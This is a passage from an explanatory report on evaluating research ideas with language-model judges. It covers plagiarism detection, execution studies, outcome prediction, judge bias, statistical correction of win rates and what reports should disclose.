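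The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either matched an earlier method step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed this. The figure was 36% when claims the researchers could not verify were included. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the 24% figure runs from about 14% to 37%. The experts had been told to expect copying, which may have made them quicker to see it, though the researchers lowered scores when the original authors disagreed. The study had no human proposals for comparison, so it does not show that people copy less.

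"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a published example from Si and colleagues, was one of the copied documents. It closely followed a 2023 paper that estimates a chatbot's uncertainty by comparing several of its answers to the same question, a method also close to the rewording idea. The proposal replaced the term "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph". The reviewers in the original study were looking for novelty and feasibility, and they did not notice the copying. Unfamiliar terms can make a known method look new.

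Automatic checks also missed overlap with existing papers. The program by Si and colleagues searches for similar papers and discards proposals that match one, but it removed only about 1% of the proposals. According to Shahid and colleagues, AI Scientist's check counts an idea as novel if it reaches its search limit without a decision.

To find out which part of such checks fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and measured how often two models detected the copying:

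| What the model could use | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory only | 32.7% | 1.3% |
| A literature search | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The original paper | 89.0% | 88.8% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they had the source paper, so finding that paper was the harder part. But the test contained only copies, so it does not show how often the models would wrongly flag an original proposal as a copy. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies the researchers gave it.

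These results are consistent with the small gains that Sternlicht and colleagues found. Recognising a copy means matching two descriptions of the same method, which models do fairly well. When an idea only partly overlaps with earlier work, judging its novelty requires a standard for how much must be new, and giving the model more papers does not provide one.

### Steps for checking a novelty claim

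A model judge can help with several parts of this work, but its grade should not be the only evidence that an idea is new.

1. **State what is supposed to be new.** For the rewording idea, the claim might be that nobody has detected false answers by comparing a chatbot's replies to differently worded questions. "A new approach to chatbot honesty" is too vague to check.

2. **Search for the mechanism in plain words.** Remove any names the proposal has invented, because the earlier paper will not contain them. Search separately for the purpose and the method, then look through the references of the closest papers and the later papers that cite them. Record the queries and the date.

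3. **Have the model compare the idea with one close paper at a time.** It should match each step of the method to a passage in the paper and list what is left over. If it finds no match, the search may have missed the right paper.

4. **Ask someone in the field to look for copying.** The reviewers who missed the copied example were experts, but nobody had asked them to look for a source. The professor who compared pairs for Sternlicht and colleagues needed about ten minutes for each, so checking a shortlist of 20 ideas might take half a day.

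5. **Test the judge with known copies.** Before using a judge on hundreds of ideas, have a model disguise ten published papers as proposals and mix them in. If the judge calls four of them novel, its novelty grades for the other ideas deserve little trust. A good result is only mildly reassuring, because deliberate copies of a single paper are easier to detect than a mixture of several.

6. **Use at least three reasonable prompts when comparing programs.** Choose them before seeing the results, run them on the same pairs and publish every win rate. If program A wins 64%, 61% and 59% of comparisons, the wording matters little. If it wins 64%, 52% and 41%, the judge has not shown which program's ideas are more novel.

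## Checking judgments against what happens when ideas are carried out

Nearly all the tests so far compare a judge with expert opinion, but experts reading a proposal are also guessing how well the idea will work. The results of carrying out ideas come too late to help anyone choose between them, but they can show which judges chose well.

### Outcomes that can serve as a check

Experimental results are the most direct check, but a poor result can come from a poor implementation. For the rewording idea, the problem might be a clumsy rule for deciding whether two replies disagree. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two models separately implemented the same 66 changes to small machine learning programs. For 58 of the changes, the two versions scored nearly the same. The exceptions included open-ended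 ideas that left choices to the implementer, and most research proposals are more open-ended than the changes tested. Results also depend on the baseline and the data, and a method can beat its baseline without being important.

Blind review of the finished paper also covers importance and soundness. But reviewers disagree about papers too, and a good idea can get low scores because the person who carried it out ran weak experiments or wrote the paper badly.

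Citations show whether other researchers noticed a paper, but they take years to accumulate, favour popular topics and well-known authors, and can come from papers that criticise it. A quicker method is to check whether later papers pursue the same idea. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models read a field's literature up to a certain date and propose up to five ideas, then had a model judge look for matches among later papers. Vague ideas are easier to match, however. Qwen2.5, an older open model, scored above GPT-4.1 but also wrote broader ideas, and the researchers could not tell how much the breadth had raised its score.

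These checks work only for ideas that somebody has carried out, so a laboratory that runs only the ideas its judge rates highest never learns whether the rejected ideas would have done better.

### What happened when 43 researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided that problem by assigning ideas at random. They took the ideas from their earlier comparison of human and machine-written proposals, where reviewers had scored them. Each of 43 researchers chose some topics and received one anonymous idea on one of those topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24.

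The researchers spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a paper of at least four pages, and 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10 for the proposals and the finished projects.

| Criterion | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished | Change | LLM ideas: proposal | LLM ideas: finished | Change |
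|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The LLM ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every criterion, which is the study's firmest result. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant on every criterion except novelty if each review counts as separate evidence. But reviews of the same paper are not independent, and when each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

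Luck may explain up to half a point of the fall. In the earlier study, the two lists of LLM ideas averaged 4.83 and 5.32 overall, while the 24 that were executed averaged 5.38, so their reviewers had probably been slightly generous. Uneven effort may also have contributed, since the LLM ideas received 94 hours of work on average and the human ideas 113. But reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless execution is unlikely to be the main cause.

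The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. Those who read proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the project would be solid if the experiments succeeded, but that there might not be a paper if they failed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that hardly any proposal reviewers had raised.

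Six of the LLM ideas, and none of the human ones, included evaluations by people that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for high excitement scores. Leaving out these six projects did not change the conclusions, but this problem is easy to check for by asking a judge whether the budget covers the promised evaluation and how exciting the idea would be without it.

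### What this means for a judge that sees only the proposal

A model that reproduced the first reviewers' scores perfectly would have put the LLM ideas 1.2 points ahead on effectiveness, but those ideas scored about 0.7 points behind once the projects were finished. Adding more experts of the same kind would probably not have corrected this, since the reviewers as a group had favoured the LLM ideas.

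Within each group, proposal scores also predicted poorly how the finished projects would score. For the LLM ideas, the correlation between a proposal's score and the finished project's score was 0.17 on effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 on excitement. For the human ideas, the correlations were 0.02, 0.16 and 0.21, respectively.

With so few projects, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 0.4 or more, so none is clearly different from zero. The proposal scores were also very noisy. If two reviewers' scores for the same proposal correlate at only about 0.12, as the earlier study's results imply, an average of two or three reviews could hardly correlate above 0.5 with anything, even if the reviewers' shared opinion predicted outcomes perfectly. The study is good evidence against trusting two or three reviews of a proposal, but a better judge might still be able to use the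 text to help predict success.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, and a 2024 model wrote the machine-generated ones. Nobody has repeated the experiment at this scale with a current idea-writing program, so the size of the fall may be different for newer programs or other topics.

### Predicting which of two ideas will do better

Researchers can also ask a judge to predict the outcome directly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper. The model read the research goal and a summary of each method, then predicted which had performed better on most of the benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

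The researchers took several precautions against the model already knowing the results:

- At least one method in every test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended.
- The literature search that supplied background papers returned nothing published after that date.
- The summaries left out all results, and students checked the test pairs against the original papers.

Untrained GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with the literature search. After training on the outcomes of the 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77.0%. When trained to write out its reasoning first, it scored only 48.0%, probably because its own explanations were poor training data.

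Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but that is hard to tell because a prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the winner in both orders. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and points out that random guessing scores about 25% under it. If GPT-4.1 never changed its pick when the order was swapped, it did no better than chance, but if it changed its pick on 30% of pairs, for example, it must have been right on 74% of the rest.

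The trained model might also have learned a shortcut. A paper's own method usually beats the baselines it reports, so a model could score well by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older method had won. They also had a model suggest other features that might indicate the winner, such as greater complexity, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it did not, so shortcuts may explain part, but not all, of the trained model's 77.0% accuracy.

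As the strictest precaution, the researchers tested the trained system on ideas that had never been public. They used 33 comparisons, each between a new idea and its baseline, from ideas that people had carried out for the project by Si and colleagues. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Always picking the new idea would also beat 50% if most of the new ideas had won, as would always picking the baseline if most had lost.

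Mule and colleagues showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. They built pairs from public leaderboards in language processing and trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 46.0%, so much of what the trained model had learned was specific to language processing.

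That study's main test does less to rule out memorization. No test idea appeared in the training pairs, but both sets covered the same years, so the models' earlier training data may have included some of the leaderboard results. Without further training, the best of the small models scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, well above GPT-4.1 (also without further training) but below the 77.0% of the model trained on similar pairs.

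### How a judge can disagree with experts and still be right

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 language researchers. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority verdict was right on 48.9% of the pairs. The trained system was right on 64.4% of the same pairs, under a stricter rule that counted a pair as right only if the system chose correctly in both orders. The difference is only seven pairs, so it could be due to chance, but the task was clearly very hard for the experts.

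Individual experts agreed with the majority vote of their group of five 75.1% of the time. Because each expert's own vote counts toward that majority, five people guessing at random between two options would average 69%.

In an invented example, experts choose between two ideas on each of 100 topics, and researchers then carry out all the ideas. The experts are right on 55 topics. When experts are this inaccurate, a judge's agreement with them is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

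| | Agrees with experts where they are right (55) | Agrees with experts where they are wrong (45) | Expert agreement | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 | 40 | 90% | 50 + 5 = 55% |
| Judge B | 40 | 10 | 50% | 40 + 35 = 75% |

Judge A scores very well in any test of agreement with experts, but it predicts no better than they do because it repeats nearly all their mistakes. Judge B agrees with the experts no more often than chance, so researchers who measured only expert agreement would reject it. Yet it is right on three quarters of the topics, because most of its disagreements are on topics the experts get wrong.

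How well agreement with experts measures a judge's accuracy depends on how accurate the experts are. If they are right on 90% of pairs, a judge that agrees with them on 90% must be right on at least 80%. If they are right on only half, a judge with the same agreement could be right on anywhere from 40% to 60%. Low agreement isn't evidence of hidden skill either, since a judge that chose at random would also agree with these experts half the time. Only the outcomes can distinguish that random judge from judge B.

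### Newer models, past results and short trial runs

Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2026 on smaller questions. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight data science competitions, with instructions to improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the rest. Five models then predicted each new score from the code and the proposed change. The ideas were new, so no model could have read the results, although people have discussed these competitions online for years.

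In the table, R² is the share of variation that the predictions and the real changes have in common, where 1 is perfect. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the average real change when a model predicted a change of 1.

| Model | R² | Correct direction | Real change per predicted change of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.7 |
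| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.6 |

Always guessing the same direction would have been right about half the time, so all five models had some skill. They also made bad mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it predicted would harm a program for recognising dog breeds. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a large decline in the program's score, but the score improved substantially.

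Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. This is true of changes that turned out to be large, but the same would be true of any imperfect forecaster, who would fail to foresee some of them. Someone using the predictions needs the last column, which shows that the real change was usually smaller than the predicted one and so suggests revising predicted changes downward. The study found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas.

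Records of earlier experiments can improve a judge's predictions more than switching to a stronger model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. Across five research settings, the rank correlation between Claude Opus 5's predictions and the real gains averaged 0.51, and it rose to 0.77 when the prompt included earlier results from the same setting. Among 13 models tried in one setting, the weakest with such records (0.64) slightly beat the strongest without them (0.62). A laboratory that has kept records of its failed experiments could easily add them to the judge's prompt.

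Models also judge ideas more accurately when they can test them briefly. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had models choose the more promising of two candidate programs for a machine learning task. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 65–67% of 1,000 pairs from reading alone. When GPT-5 could run small experiments for five minutes before choosing, its accuracy was 78.5%. Thirty minutes raised it to 82.8%, and four hours only to 84.0%.

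Ready-to-run programs are easier to try than a written proposal, but someone could still try the rewording idea this way in an afternoon, with 50 trivia questions instead of 1,000. Fifty questions would be too few to tell whether rewording works better than the chatbot's stated confidence if the two are close. They would be enough to show whether a chatbot repeats most of its false answers in all five wordings, which would mean the idea doesn't work.

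### What the Elo ratings in Google's Co-Scientist were tested against

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes scientific hypotheses and ranks them by Elo ratings, based on comparisons that a model judges. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose with computing time. The paper presents this as evidence that the hypotheses were improving, but this assumes that higher-rated hypotheses are better.

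The researchers checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with known answers. The system's highest-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. This shows that the ratings can pick out correct answers, but a model can often recognise an exam answer from established knowledge, which cannot yet show whether a new hypothesis is true. The researchers note that the Elo measure is "not based on independent ground truth".

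Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than 2.5, the average across any four ranked systems, so this comparison adds little evidence.

Some of the hypotheses were tested in the laboratory. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of them inhibited cancer cells. In another test, of three drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease, one worked. Separately, the top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a discovery that another team had made but not yet published.

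These successes show that Co-Scientist can produce hypotheses worth testing, but they don't validate the ratings. The drugs all came from the top of the ranking, and experts then chose among them, so the successes may be largely due to the experts. To test the ratings, the laboratory would also have to try some low-ranked drugs, chosen at random. If three out of five of those also inhibited cancer cells, the Elo ratings would not have helped to identify effective drugs.

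## Deciding whether to use a model judge, correcting its errors and reporting the result

A laboratory can rarely wait to judge its ideas until they have been carried out, so it usually has to choose between a model judge, a panel of experts and a mix of the two. The choice depends on the direction of the model's errors and the consequences of a wrong answer.

### The arguments for a model judge

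Expert time is scarce and expensive. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each of their 298 reviews, about $7,450 in all, and a group that changes its program every week cannot pay that much each time. Zheng and colleagues gave the same reason for using models to judge chatbots, and added that a model can explain its verdicts. Model verdicts are cheaper but can be much less informative. In the worked example below, 1,000 of them carry about as much information as ten expert verdicts.

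Averaging the scores of several experts partly cancels their individual errors, whereas a single model judge repeats its own. The judge can therefore be less reliable than a panel of experts even if it agrees with them as often as they agree with one another. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the experts share, as the reviewers who preferred the machine-written proposals in the execution study seem to have done.

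A third argument for using a model judge is that it applies one rubric to thousands of ideas, but the rubric may not settle what the grades mean. When Hirota and colleagues gave judges only a rubric for business ideas, the judges' grades agreed with the experts' little better than chance on many criteria. Adding examples of past expert grades improved agreement. Without such examples, a judge can consistently apply a different standard from the one the laboratory wants.

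The best argument is that newer judges agree with experts more often. In Ideation Arena, agreement rose from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 72.6% for the best judge. However, a judge that does well on one kind of idea may not do as well on another. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the sentence about reviewers from their novelty prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs of human ideas fell by about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. Testing only human ideas would have suggested that GPT-5.4 was the steadier judge, but it was the one that lost more than 50 points when the pairs included generated ideas.

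### The argument against

Si and colleagues warn that replacing human reviewers with a model may mean "trading variance for bias". Reviewers' verdicts vary, but a model's may be consistent because it responds to the same irrelevant cue every time.

Suppose two programs write equally good ideas, but the judge picks one program's ideas 55% of the time because they sound more confident. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the result looks like a tie, but with 10,000 pairs it falls to about one point and the lead looks certain. Because the judge is inexpensive, researchers can collect enough verdicts to make even a small bias statistically significant.

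Researchers can test for known cues and remove many of them by rewriting the ideas to a common template. That helps with length and formatting, but nobody can test for a cue they haven't thought of. Irrelevant cues sway experts too. Because any judge can respond consistently to an irrelevant cue, consistency is no evidence of accuracy, however many verdicts a study collects.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the judge's errors favour one side in the particular comparison. A laboratory can measure this by comparing the judge's verdicts with a sample of expert verdicts.

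### What a mistake would cost

Discarding weak drafts is the easiest use of a model judge to justify, because a program that has written 200 drafts can write more to replace the good ones it loses. The experts in the study by Hirota and colleagues first graded how specific an idea was and skipped the other criteria if it was too vague. A model could do the same first pass. Experts can then check the loss by reading 20 rejected drafts chosen at random. If they would have kept two, the estimate is that about 10% of the rejected drafts were good, though with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

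A wrong choice between two versions of a program wastes some development time but can be reversed after a later test. Some biases also cancel when both versions use the same model and format. But the versions are often close in quality, which is when model judges are least reliable, so using one for this choice is reasonable only if the lead is large and remains when the order and wording change.

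A claim that AI ideas are better than human ones needs expert evaluation. A model judge's self-preference and differences in style could both bias the result in the same direction, and other researchers will cite it without seeing the ideas. For such a task, Si and colleagues say there is "no substitute for a large-scale expert evaluation". Even expert evaluation only supports a claim about how good the proposals look, and a claim that the ideas work better needs results from carrying them out.

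Allocating funds leaves the least room for error. A biased judge would turn down the same kinds of applicant every time, and applicants would soon learn to tailor their proposals to it. A model can help by listing related papers or missing steps, but its grade should not decide who gets the money.

### A procedure for testing the judge

The test should use the ideas that the judge will evaluate. Suppose a laboratory wants to compare programs A and B on 1,000 topics.

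1. Fix the model snapshot, the prompt, the tie rule and the result that would count as a success before seeing any verdicts. Any trial and error with the prompt should use separate ideas, because choosing the wording that agrees best with the experts makes the agreement look better than it is.

2. Draw a random sample of the pairs. Published papers are a poor substitute, and so is a selection of clear-cut cases.

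3. Have experts compare the sampled pairs without knowing which program wrote which idea. At least three people should judge some of the same pairs, so that their agreement with one another is known.

4. Run the judge on those pairs in both orders, then test it with padded copies and with two or three reasonable rewordings of the prompt.

5. Compare the judge with the experts separately on the pairs where they preferred A and the pairs where they preferred B. One overall agreement figure can hide errors that all favour the same program.

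A judge's preference for length is sometimes justified. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a test on news summaries in which humans also scored longer summaries higher. Removing the judge's preference for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The test covered only 20 articles, but it is a good reason to check a correction against expert verdicts before applying it.

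The sample has to be larger than many studies use. If a judge agrees with experts on 70% of pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 pairs, nine with 100 and six with 200. Detecting one-sided errors requires even more pairs. With 50 pairs in each direction, a judge that is equally accurate in both could easily appear to be right on 78% of pairs in one direction and 62% in the other. One expert would need about 33 hours to judge 200 pairs at ten minutes each, the pace of the professor who helped Sternlicht and colleagues.

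### Whether the judge could take an expert's place

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to use a model judge. The procedure leaves out one expert at a time and checks, for each idea, whether the judge's grade or the omitted expert's grade is closer to the remaining experts' grades. It needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 ideas.

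Suppose that on 100 ideas the judge is closer on 25, the first expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 45, so the expert leads by five percentage points. The judge may trail by some margin because a model is much cheaper, and the recommended margin for experts is 20 points. The judge passes against this expert if the lead is significantly smaller than 20 points, as it is here (p-value about 0.02). With 50 ideas and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.08, and the judge would fail. The judge passes overall if it passes against at least half of the experts after a correction for running several tests.

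The allowance is generous enough that, with 300 ideas, a judge that trailed every expert by ten points could pass despite being significantly worse than each of them. Even so, none of the six models the paper tried, including GPT-4o, passed on MT-Bench with any prompt. MT-Bench, the source of the 85% agreement figure, was the only one of the ten datasets where every model failed, though each expert there had judged only about 80 pairs.

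*AltRA-Test*, which works when different experts grade different ideas, is stricter in one way. By default, it allows disagreement among three experts to rise by at most 10% when the judge replaces one of them. With the standard prompt, judges from 2026 and some older open models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Choosing each judge's best prompt afterwards raised this to 95, which is probably slightly too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt and GPT-5.6 Terra on eight of 17, but none of the datasets consisted of research ideas.

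When experts hardly agree, a judge is likely to fail the older test because there is no clear consensus for it to match. In *AltRA-Test*, however, the allowance grows with the experts' disagreement, and even a judge that answers at random can start to pass once their agreement falls below 0.1. The paper therefore recommends the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the reviewers of untested ideas in the study by Si and colleagues was probably lower than that, so a pass on those ideas would have been little evidence that the judge was reliable.

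Neither test checks which program the judge's errors favour. A judge can pass and still give the wrong winner.

### Correcting a one-sided win rate

In most evaluations, researchers treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or combine several prompts and hope that the errors cancel, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). If experts have labelled a sample, researchers can instead estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and use those error rates to correct the results.

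Suppose a judge sides with program A in 90% of the pairs where experts prefer A, and in 50% of the pairs where they prefer B. If t is the share of all pairs where experts would prefer A, the judge's win rate for A will be

observed rate = 0.9 × t + 0.5 × (1 − t)

An observed rate of 55% then gives

t = (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.125

The judge's results put A slightly ahead, but experts would prefer A in only 12.5% of pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening.

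The direction of the judge's errors matters more here than their number. The judge in this example agrees with the experts on 55% of pairs. Suppose another judge agrees with them 60% of the time, whether they prefer A or B. If it also gave A a 55% win rate, A's true win rate among experts would be (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40), or 75%. The two judges have similar accuracy and give A the same win rate, but the experts would strongly prefer B in the first case and A in the second.

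The answer is also very sensitive to the two error rates, which come from a limited sample:

| Judge sides with A where experts prefer A | Judge sides with A where experts prefer B | True rate implied by an observed 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 30% |
| 90% | 45% | 22% |
| 90% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 55% | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |

A ten-point change in the 50% affects the answer much more than the same change in the 90%, because B's idea is better in most pairs.

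Now suppose the experts labelled 160 random pairs, preferring A in 20 and B in 140. The judge picked A in 18 of the 20 and 70 of the 140, then gave A a 55% win rate on 1,000 further pairs. With the interval Lee and colleagues recommend, A's true win rate could be from 0% to about 35%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 160 labelled pairs, so collecting a million more model verdicts would hardly narrow the interval.

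The laboratory would have done better to ignore the judge and use only the experts' verdicts. The experts preferred A in 20 of 160 pairs, which is also 12.5%, with an interval of roughly 8% to 18%.

### When correction helps

Lee and colleagues calculated that their correction beats using the expert labels alone only if the judge agrees with experts on at least about 85% of pairs, even with unlimited model verdicts. This figure assumes the most favourable case, in which the judge is equally accurate in both directions and the programs are evenly matched. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier chat benchmark. The 72.6% agreement in Ideation Arena is well below 85%.

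Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to combine the two kinds of verdict. It starts from the experts' result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the further pairs − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

The original method sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes uncertainty, so a poor judge gets little weight. In the example, λ is about 0.15. If the judge had given A 58% on the further pairs instead of 55%, PPI++ would have moved the estimate from 12.5% to about 13%, and the simple formula would have moved it to 20%. The 1,000 model verdicts reduce the uncertainty about as much as ten more expert verdicts would. If the programs were evenly matched and the judge were right 90% of the time in both directions, the model verdicts would reduce it about as much as 200 more expert verdicts.

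Lee and colleagues prefer the simple formula because it still works if A's true win rate differs between the labelled pairs and the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This is useful when reusing old labels. When the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs under study, the formula has no such advantage, and PPI++ is the better default.

Correcting a judge's verdicts with error rates from other programs can make a comparison less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two small models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at marking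 Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting the gap between the judge's two rates as a warning sign. In the worked example, the gap is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A gap of 1 would mean a perfect judge and 0 a useless one. In the biology test, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. When the gap is small, the right response is to make a weaker claim, because trying more formulas would tempt the researcher to keep whichever answer looks best.

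A researcher can correct five-point grades in the same way but needs 25 rates instead of two, one for each pairing of the grade an idea deserves with the grade the judge gives it. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-grade version with a judge that overused the middle of the scale. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 of 1,000 items when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate to about 265. It also raised the standard error from 2 items to 12, and rare grades would need many more labels.

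Corrections of this kind do not fix individual verdicts. Among the labelled pairs in the worked example, the experts agreed with only 18 of the judge's 88 verdicts for A, but with 70 of its 72 verdicts for B. A laboratory choosing which ideas to pursue could give more weight to the verdicts for B, but the corrected win rate would not show which of A's ideas were good. The correction also treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so any mistake they share carries over into the result.

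### What a report must state

A reader needs the following to decide whether to believe a result from a model judge:

- The purpose of the evaluation, and whether the model judged finished ideas or produced labels for some other use, which *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks every such paper to make clear.
- The exact model snapshot, the dates of the calls, the temperature or reasoning setting, and the number of calls behind each verdict.
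- The full prompts and rubric, which of them the researchers fixed in advance, and the results from any others they tried.
- How many ideas came from each program, how the researchers selected and rewrote them, and what related papers the judge could read.
- The tie rule and the share of ties. Sternlicht and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 could tie on 35% of pairs. If A wins 40%, loses 25% and ties 35%, its win rate is 40%, 57.5% or 62%, depending on whether ties count as losses, count as half a win or drop out.
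- Who the experts were, how the researchers recruited and instructed them, how many ideas each one judged, whether they knew the source of the ideas, and how well they agreed with one another.
- How often the judge matched the experts in each direction, with intervals, and separately for each program if it graded ideas one at a time.
- The results of the order, length and wording tests, including the unfavourable ones.
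- The raw result beside any corrected one, with the formula, the number of expert labels, and an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.
- Every idea, grade, verdict and written reason, in a form that others can download, because the model itself may be gone within a year or two.
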